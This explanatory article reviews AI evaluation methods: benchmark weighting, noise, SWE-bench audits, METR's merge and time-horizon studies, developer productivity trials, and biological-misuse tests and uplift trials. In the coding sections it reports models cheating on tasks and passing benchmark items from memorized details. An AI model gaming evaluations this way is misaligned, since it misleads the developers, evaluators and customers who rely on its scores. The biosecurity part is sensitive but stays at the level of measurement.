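Mathematics questions scored poorly. Of the 317 questions with value scores, 52 were mathematical, and each was beaten by some general-knowledge question, meaning one that scored at least as well on both scales and better on one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 97% of the general-knowledge questions were beaten too, and only eight questions in the whole sample were not. If those eight had been drawn at random from the sample, there would have been nearly a one-in-four chance that none was mathematical. Comparing the whole distributions gives stronger evidence. Mathematics scored lower at almost every point of the ranking, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap on augmentation (p < 0.001), though the evidence for automation was weaker (p = 0.044).

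The augmentation scale is also ambiguous. Haupt and colleagues treat it as how much human involvement workers want to keep, but Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration "would be needed". A worker who loves a task and one who just thinks an AI would do it badly could give the same answer.

The ranking of individual questions also depends on who labels them and how. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation. When Haupt and colleagues counted all five activities equally, the correlation for automation fell to 0.33. The average disadvantage of mathematics remained after relabelling by each of the two people, although with one person's labels it was very small on augmentation.

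Haupt and colleagues say that worker preferences leave out consumers, students, scientific users, safety and long-run innovation. These omissions matter particularly for mathematics, which could be useful to science even if few office workers want help with it.

### What it costs to improve a score

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch for *EvoLM*, varying the amount of each kind of training. To estimate improvability, Haupt and colleagues used versions of these models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three differed in pretraining, nine in fine-tuning and nine in reinforcement learning. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the probability of a correct answer against the amount of training, then divided the price of a unit of training by the line's slope.

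| Cheapest kind of training | Share of questions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

These costs appear to be for raising the probability of a correct answer by 100 percentage points. A gain of 10 points would cost a tenth as much, or $850 for the median question in the first row.

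The differences are large, but they may have little to do with the questions themselves. All the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in EvoLM used mathematical problems. One of the cheap questions in the audit concerns theories of public relations, and fine-tuning supposedly raises its score by 10 points for $385. Qi and colleagues found that more fine-tuning on mathematics could lower scores on other subjects. The cost of raising a public relations score with mathematics training is a poor guide to what a developer would pay to raise it with relevant examples.

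The slopes are also uncertain. A HellaSwag question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th by cost, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd. The cheapest of three uncertain estimates will tend to be too low. The price of fine-tuning also looks too low, by a factor of three. Haupt and colleagues assume that an example has 250 tokens (pieces of words) at $2.40 per million, which comes to $0.0006. They get $0.0002 by multiplying the input tokens by 0.75 and the output tokens by 0.25, without explaining why. At the higher price, a fine-tuning example would cost more than a reinforcement-learning prompt, which they put at $0.0005, so some questions would probably move to another row of the table.

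Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights push developers towards questions that fine-tuning can improve and away from those that need pretraining, and that better weights would correct this. But in their formula, xw/(x + rs), the weight rises with x, so for questions of equal value and noise, the best weights favour those that are cheaper to improve even more than equal weights do. A developer who works on the cheaper questions first is using money well unless the expensive ones are more valuable, which the audit doesn't show.

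### Noise between training runs

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models that answer differently, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small language models with different random seeds, the numbers that determine both. Haupt and colleagues used eight runs of the 410-million-parameter model, at ten stages of training, and measured how much the result on each question varied between runs.

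The typical standard deviation was 0.261 for a HellaSwag question and 0.071 for an MMLU question. Part of this difference arises because right-or-wrong scores are noisiest when accuracy, p, is near 50%, and the model got about 51% on a typical HellaSwag question but 16% on a typical MMLU question. Haupt and colleagues divided by √(p(1 − p)) to remove this effect, which gave 0.615 for HellaSwag and 0.198 for MMLU, still roughly a threefold difference.

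They trace the rest to how the questions were written. HellaSwag uses wrong endings chosen because weak models would rate them as plausible, which leaves the right answer and its closest rival almost tied. A slight change in training can reverse their order.

MMLU's low noise is less impressive than it sounds. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25%. A model that gets 16% hasn't learned the material, and its answers barely change between runs because it keeps making the same mistakes. A question that every run gets wrong has no noise, but it can't be used to tell which run is better. A larger model that knows some of the answers might well vary more between runs.

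Haupt and colleagues also do not state which eight of the ten available seeds at this size they used. Van der Wal and colleagues report that two of the ten were outliers, with sudden jumps in error during training. Leaving out those two would understate the risk, because an expensive run that goes wrong is what a cautious developer worries about.

More important for the weights, they estimated the noise in each question separately, but not how it is correlated across questions. When a benchmark has many questions, a tiny error shared across them affects the average more than a large error on any one. For example, a benchmark might have 10,000 questions, each with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.26 percentage points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, it is 2.6 points.

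### From three rankings to a set of weights

Haupt and colleagues rank the questions by value, cost and noise but never calculate v*. They leave the choice of r and of a single measure of value to later work. Calculating v* would also require the missing information about pairs of questions in both Σ and M. Without it, nobody can tell whether mathematics questions should get less weight. Qi and colleagues found that after enough pretraining on mathematical text, further training on mathematics also improved some other kinds of reasoning. When that happens, a precise mathematics question could deserve a high weight for the same reason as the worthless question in the example.

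As in the bonus model, noise doesn't affect the best weights when the developer is risk-neutral. If r = 0 and M has an inverse, the formula reduces to v* = w. M cannot have an inverse in the audit, because the audit covers thousands of questions but only three kinds of training. Many sets of weights then lead to the same effort, but w is still one of the best. The evaluator of a risk-neutral developer therefore has no reason to give HellaSwag less weight than its value.

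Some benchmarks already weight by value. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which tests AI systems on office work, reports one score that weights each task by the human labour time it takes and another that weights it by an estimated price. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) weights occupations by their sector's share of GDP and their own share of the sector's employment. Both are attempts to use w directly, with no adjustment for noise. Value can also mean quite different things, since a task that workers would gladly hand over may be neither long nor expensive.

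A more serious limitation is that Haupt and colleagues define value as w·y, a weighted sum of the scores. A skill that no question tests therefore gets no weight, however much it matters to users. For example, asking users for missing details might have helped people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, but no weighting of multiple-choice answers would reward it.

The gap may be large for ordinary work too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed which benchmark scores rise and fall together across models. A benchmark's loading on a factor is roughly the strength of the link between them. GDPval, in which judges compare models' output on economically valuable tasks, had a loading of 0.84 on a factor for realistic work but only 0.13 on a factor for academic knowledge. This is a pattern among existing models and doesn't show the effect of training, but it suggests that reweighting academic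 questions is a poor substitute for testing models on realistic work.

The algebra is easy to repair. Let f be the value of a unit of each kind of training, as in the bonus model, whether or not any question measures that value. The best weights are then

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹AC⁻¹f

Measuring f is the hard part, because the evaluator would have to observe how each kind of training changes results in actual use.

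Like the bonus model, this one leaves out the people who read the scores, so it doesn't include the loss to a hospital that buys the worse of two language models because of a lucky score. In practice, such losses may be the main harm caused by noise.

Haupt and colleagues also note that questions in the same benchmark often share authors and topics, so the statistical tests overstate the evidence. The models are far smaller than leading ones, and the models used for cost come from different families than those used for noise. The researchers don't know whether noise would grow or shrink in larger models.

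They do relax two of the model's simplifications. The first is that each extra unit of training always has the same effect. In EvoLM, though, the gains from repeating the same fine-tuning data levelled off after about eight passes. With diminishing returns, the formula keeps the same form, but M now depends on how much the developer trains, which in turn depends on v. The evaluator therefore has to search for weights that satisfy the equation when M is calculated at the training effort those weights lead to. Several sets of weights may do this, and not all of them are optimal.

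The second simplification is that there is only one developer. In the extended version, two identical, risk-neutral developers compete, and the one with the higher score wins a larger prize. Both pay for training, but only the winner's model reaches users, so w/2 replaces w. A number that depends on the gap between the prizes replaces r, and it can be negative.

Precise questions should get more weight when the gap is small, as before. When it is large enough, both developers spend too much trying to win, and the evaluator should favour noisy questions because they make extra effort less likely to decide the contest. For the two questions with separate training in the earlier example, this switch happens at a gap of about 3.7. At a gap of about 7.1, the noisy question should get nearly twice the weight of the precise one. Even then, picking the wrong winner doesn't harm users, because the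 two developers train equally hard and their models are equally good.

### Choosing tests by signal and noise alone

Developers also use benchmarks privately, to decide how to train their next model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) looks for benchmarks that make these decisions more reliable. For example, a developer might train a small model on each of two datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that gave the better result. This works only if large models trained on the two datasets would rank in the same order as the small ones.

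"Signal and Noise" defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models of similar size, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training, also divided by the average. The paper tests the ratio of signal to noise using models trained on 25 different datasets. It measures decision accuracy, which is how often a pair of small models ranks the same way as the corresponding pair of 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.791. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

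When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, the test became much shorter, yet decision accuracy rose by 2.6%. Low ratios were sometimes a sign of bad questions. Earlier researchers had found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios.

A bigger gain came from scoring answers by how much probability the model gave to the correct text, measured in bits per byte, instead of marking them right or wrong. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio of 1-billion-parameter models from 1.9 to 88.6. The accuracy of decisions based on 150-million-parameter models rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Small models can rarely solve such problems, but they can still differ in the probability they give to the correct solution.

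The two papers seem to disagree about HellaSwag, but they measured different kinds of noise. Haupt and colleagues measured changes on single questions between training runs of a very small model. Heineman and colleagues measured changes in the whole score near the end of one run, and found HellaSwag less noisy than MMLU at all four of the larger model sizes they examined. Its relative noise was 0.5% against MMLU's 1.0% at the smallest of these sizes, and 0.3% against 1.2% at the largest. Many HellaSwag answers can flip while the total barely moves, because gains and losses cancel. For a developer who cares about the published total, noise in the whole score is more relevant, though measuring it within one run leaves out some of the differences between runs.

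The disagreement over mathematics is about value, which the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure. Minerva MATH isn't among the tests in Haupt and colleagues' audit, but someone who chose benchmarks by that ratio would keep it regardless of what workers think of mathematics. The ratio would also be high for Truong and Koyejo's tutorial-site benchmark if only some of the models had trained on the site, because the models' scores would then be far apart and stable.

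If all questions are equally valuable, the two approaches will often agree, since a score that training can easily move tends to have both high improvability and high signal. They differ when some questions are more valuable than others. Suppose the two questions have noise variances of 0.25 and 4, each has its own kind of training, and the precise one is worth only a tenth as much as the noisy one. The precise question's signal-to-noise ratio is four times as high, so ranking by that ratio would put it first. With r = 1, Haupt and colleagues' formula gives it a weight of 0.08 and the noisy question 0.2, and with r = 0 the weights are 0.1 and 1.

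## Coding agents: automated tests, maintainers' judgement and field trials

No choice of weights can reward a skill that none of the questions test. An evaluator who suspects such a gap has to measure the work another way. Researchers have tried several with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands until they have finished a programming task. They have scored the agents' code with automated tests, asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept it, and run field trials that time programmers working with and without AI. Automated tests are the easiest of these to repeat, but field trials come closest to measuring what an employer paying for an agent wants to know.

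### How tests score a patch

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer fixed in a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and then merge into the main code or reject. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to catch damage to the rest of the software. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

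Running the same tests on the same patch usually gives the same result, so this score has little noise. But programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that is just as good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task never mentions that name, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.

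OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% of audited tasks found to be flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the real share may be higher, since auditing failures is unlikely to reveal tests that are too lenient. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

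Some models seem to have passed flawed tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included details from release notes that named a parameter the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Such memorization is a differential bias if some models have seen more of the tasks than others, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to scores.

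OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

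A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks has passed about 587, and even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 56 of those must be broken. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Flawed tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct it.

### Tests of speed

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can make a program faster, but running times vary from one run to the next. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the human-written reference patch for each of 740 such tasks three times on each of four types of cloud computer. Each benchmark has its own rule for how clearly a reference patch must outperform the original code. The patches met their benchmark's rule in every run for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in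 GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf.

SWE-Perf had the steadiest timings of the three benchmarks, with a typical standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points, but its signal was weak. Its median reference patch reduced running time by 0.03% on the benchmark's own cautious measure, compared with more than 50% for the other two benchmarks. An evaluator would need nearly 9,000 runs to detect a 0.03% effect at two standard errors.

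An agent's rank also depends on the formula for combining task scores. GSO and SWE-fficiency ranked the same eight agents but ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. Under SWE-fficiency's formula, an agent's ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for very slow results, six of the eight agents changed rank.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

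A patch that passes its tests may still be code that nobody wants to maintain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, first examined this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

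Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16, so the study is weak evidence of the size of the gap but better evidence of its causes. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked adequate documentation, neither of which the hidden tests measure. These problems were about as common among the patches that had failed. A yes-or-no verdict on merging also leaves out how much time the agent had saved. METR estimated that a person could fix the four patches in 26 minutes each on average, while the original tasks had taken 1.3 hours.

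In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For its main results, METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would reject. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches people had written, although they may have recognized some.

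METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. This is the study's only evidence of how consistent such judgements are. METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and had one maintainer for each of the other projects, so the study doesn't show how often two maintainers would disagree about a patch, or how often one would change their mind. Some of the rejections may be noise, caused by chance. Others may have systematic causes, either standards that have risen since the original merge or the absence of the automatic checks that maintainers normally see.

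On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points above the share of their patches that maintainers would merge. METR then divided the merge rates by 0.68, so that human patches score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, which is the best estimate of the test score's misalignment. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and a merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

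METR gives that estimate a standard error of 2.7 points, but treats the 68% as exact. The 68% comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Allowing for this raises the standard error of the gap to about 4 points and gives a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 33 points. METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. They accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, which would mean that 58% were good enough if the assumption holds. If maintainers wrongly accept one bad patch in ten, the share that were good enough falls to 51%.

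Even at the low end, this bias is large. By the break-even rule for mean squared error, a noiseless score that is off by 24 points is about as accurate as maintainers' adjusted verdicts on six or seven randomly chosen attempts.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, and that difference is too large to be sampling noise. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was strict. METR notes that each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. The merge rate therefore understates what an agent could achieve with feedback.

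OpenAI's engineers mostly complained that tests reject good patches, while METR's maintainers rejected patches that the tests had accepted. A benchmark can have both faults. But when METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task, fewer than OpenAI's audit might suggest. The 31 patches weren't a random sample, and they came from different projects than the examples OpenAI describes. A test may also be unfair even if it didn't reject a correct patch from these agents.

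### Time horizons

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results of tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the time horizon. T is measured in hours, which are easier to relate to real work than a percentage, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. METR calculated horizons from its SWE-bench data twice, first using the automated tests to determine success and then using the maintainers' judgement.

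| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The exact minutes are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the tests seem to be biased by different amounts for different developers' models. It is unclear whether the bias is also growing. Across all five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

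The choice of scoring rule matters even more for recent models, some of which cheat. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. None of that spread is sampling noise, because only the scoring rule changes.

Each figure also has sampling noise, which is worst for long horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so a horizon of several days is an extrapolation. If k = 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to pass rates of 59%, 90% and 97% on those tasks. With 20 such tasks, the standard error at 90% is almost 7 percentage points. A true horizon of 71 hours could therefore easily be measured as 270 hours by chance, but very rarely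 as 11.3.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the decision being made. A customer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, but someone asking whether the model could have done the task honestly learns nothing from that run. Results also depend on the program that runs the model, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticises METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools.

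*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 to such tools rather than to better models.

### Trials with working programmers

Employers want to know whether programmers finish sooner with AI. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

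Those tools are now old. METR started another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

If we treat the two results for the original developers as independent, they differ by a little over two standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much had changed, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

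Suppose developers keep one task in five out of a trial, and AI would halve the time spent on those tasks and cut it by 4% on the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is about 13%, but the trial will measure 4%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) makes deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of 20%.

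Hours also became hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering other designs. It could assign each developer to work with or without AI for all their tasks, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. Either design would stop developers from picking tasks. With the first, more developers would refuse to join and the results would be noisier. With the second, the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work.

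### From more code to more software

Company records cover people who would never join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, merged pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their level in early 2025.

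Not all of that increase came from AI, and estimates of AI's contribution depend on how researchers estimate what would have happened without it. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed a 46% increase to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compared each developer only with people who had not yet started using AI, found average increases of about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

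The engineers knew the goal, so they had a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests they didn't. He and colleagues also estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Together, these findings are good evidence against the most obvious kinds of gaming, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having.

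Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was probably no sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. A merge at this company is therefore weaker evidence of good code than a merge decision in METR's study.

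The trend elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for pull requests with traceable AI use than for others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 13–23% of respondents had AI generate review comments autonomously.

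Code can be merged without being released to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete and both main kinds of coding agent.

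| Output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An evaluator could thus report anything from a 30% gain to a seventeenfold one, depending on what they count. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks: people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage with equal weights, this elasticity gives

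output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the code arriving from the previous stage and h is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling x raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

Few benchmarks test the work around these bottlenecks. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 claimed to cover any organizational aspect of work, such as getting approval or finding information that other people hold. Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation.

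Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Total use is also an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time for apps and may switch to better ones without spending more time on apps overall. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which many coding agents work on.

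### What each measure is good for

Automated tests have mostly practical advantages. METR points out that they are reusable, quick and need no human reviewer. Developers can also run every model on the same tasks. If two versions of an agent each pass about 75% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.7 percentage points when their results are independent, and usually less because both versions attempt the same tasks. A developer can repeat this comparison for every new version. METR's second trial took months and produced an interval 24 points wide for the new developers. By the time METR published the results, Anthropic had released two more generations of its leading model.

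Two versions from the same developer probably also share most of the test's bias, so most of it cancels when they are compared. That assumption is less safe for models from rival companies, as GPT-5's results show, and it can fail even for a single developer that trains heavily on tasks that tests can score.

| Measure | Decisions it can support | Decisions it supports poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Choosing between versions of one agent; rejecting an agent with a very low score | Predicting how many real problems an agent will resolve |
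| Maintainers' reviews | Deciding how much human work an agent's patches need | Frequent comparisons of small changes |
| Time horizon | Following large changes in ability over several years | Deciding whether a model that cheats has crossed a threshold |
| Randomized trials | Estimating time saved for the people and tasks included | Ranking many models, or judging tools people refuse to work without |
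| Records of code and releases | Finding where work piles up after adoption | Isolating the effect of one model |

A company choosing between two agents could use tests to narrow the field, then ask its own maintainers to review passing patches without knowing which agent wrote them. With 60 patches from each agent and merge rates near 40%, the difference in merge rates would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate agents of similar quality, but precise enough to identify an agent whose patches pass the tests and then need rewriting. The same maintainers should review both sets, so that their strictness affects both agents equally.

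## Biological misuse: written tests and laboratory trials

Evaluators want to know how much an AI system raises a person's real ability to cause biological harm. An employer can eventually find out whether a coding agent was worth its price, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with biological weapons, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes. They can give a model a written test, or run an uplift trial in which people attempt harmless laboratory work with or without AI.

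### What the written tests measure

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a question set that includes about 1,270 biology questions. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. At 80% accuracy on the biology questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,270), or 1.1 percentage points.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work because its questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and virologists who took parts of it averaged 22%. Novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models at the time of the article scored 55% to 61% on their own.

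With 322 questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The lead over the experts is far too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap between the best and worst of those recent models might be due to chance. Some developers report scores on only part of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need images. With the remaining 107, the standard error is nearly 5 points.

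More questions would make these scores more precise, but we wouldn't learn much more about the target. Presumably the virologists who averaged 22% can get experiments to work in their own laboratories, so the test measures something narrower than practical skill. It leaves out finding materials and equipment, working with one's hands, noticing that something has gone wrong and keeping at it for weeks. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask.

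*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides the path to a weapon into stages and finds that the evidence weakens along the way. Models help a lot with the first stage, forming an idea, and their scores there are near the ceiling. They also help substantially with design, but could still improve. For the whole path, the estimated uplift is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next.

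Some newer tests cover more of the process. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that require both biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a check outside the benchmark, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. If such robots become easy to use, manual skill will matter less, and tests that don't measure it will become less misleading.

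Adding a person to a written test also narrows the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background took written tests and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did computer-based tasks, with no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports the study's main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

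### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, four fifths of them undergraduates, and offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

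The participants received goals but no instructions or training in the techniques. The tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were not linked into one process. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the primary endpoint, the result by which they would judge the trial, would be success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

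| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, from a pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row compares four people with five. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order.

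The cell culture result for all participants just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), while the result for regular attenders met it (p = 0.025). The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may stop attending when the work is going badly, and leaving them out can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

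The last row comes from an analysis that they devised afterwards because so few people had finished. It combines all five tasks in the trial and allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. On this analysis, models raise the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an 86% probability that they help at all. (Its upper limit matches that of the first row by coincidence.)

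The effect was so small partly because the models were often wrong. In the cloning task, they frequently recommended unsuitable materials, and novices are poorly placed to notice such errors. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analyzed the participants' transcripts. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they concluded that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, because the models often gave incorrect advice.

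As in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, the result reflects the users' habits as well as the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. However, neither heavier use of models nor more uploads predicted success at cell culture.

### What the null result excludes

The trial did rule out the effect most people expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the primary endpoint before the results were in. The median forecast was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The trial's designers had assumed 18.8% and 40.4%.

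Four successes in 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the true success rate with models, well below either figure. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, which excludes both the forecasters' 15-point gain and the designers' 22-point gain.

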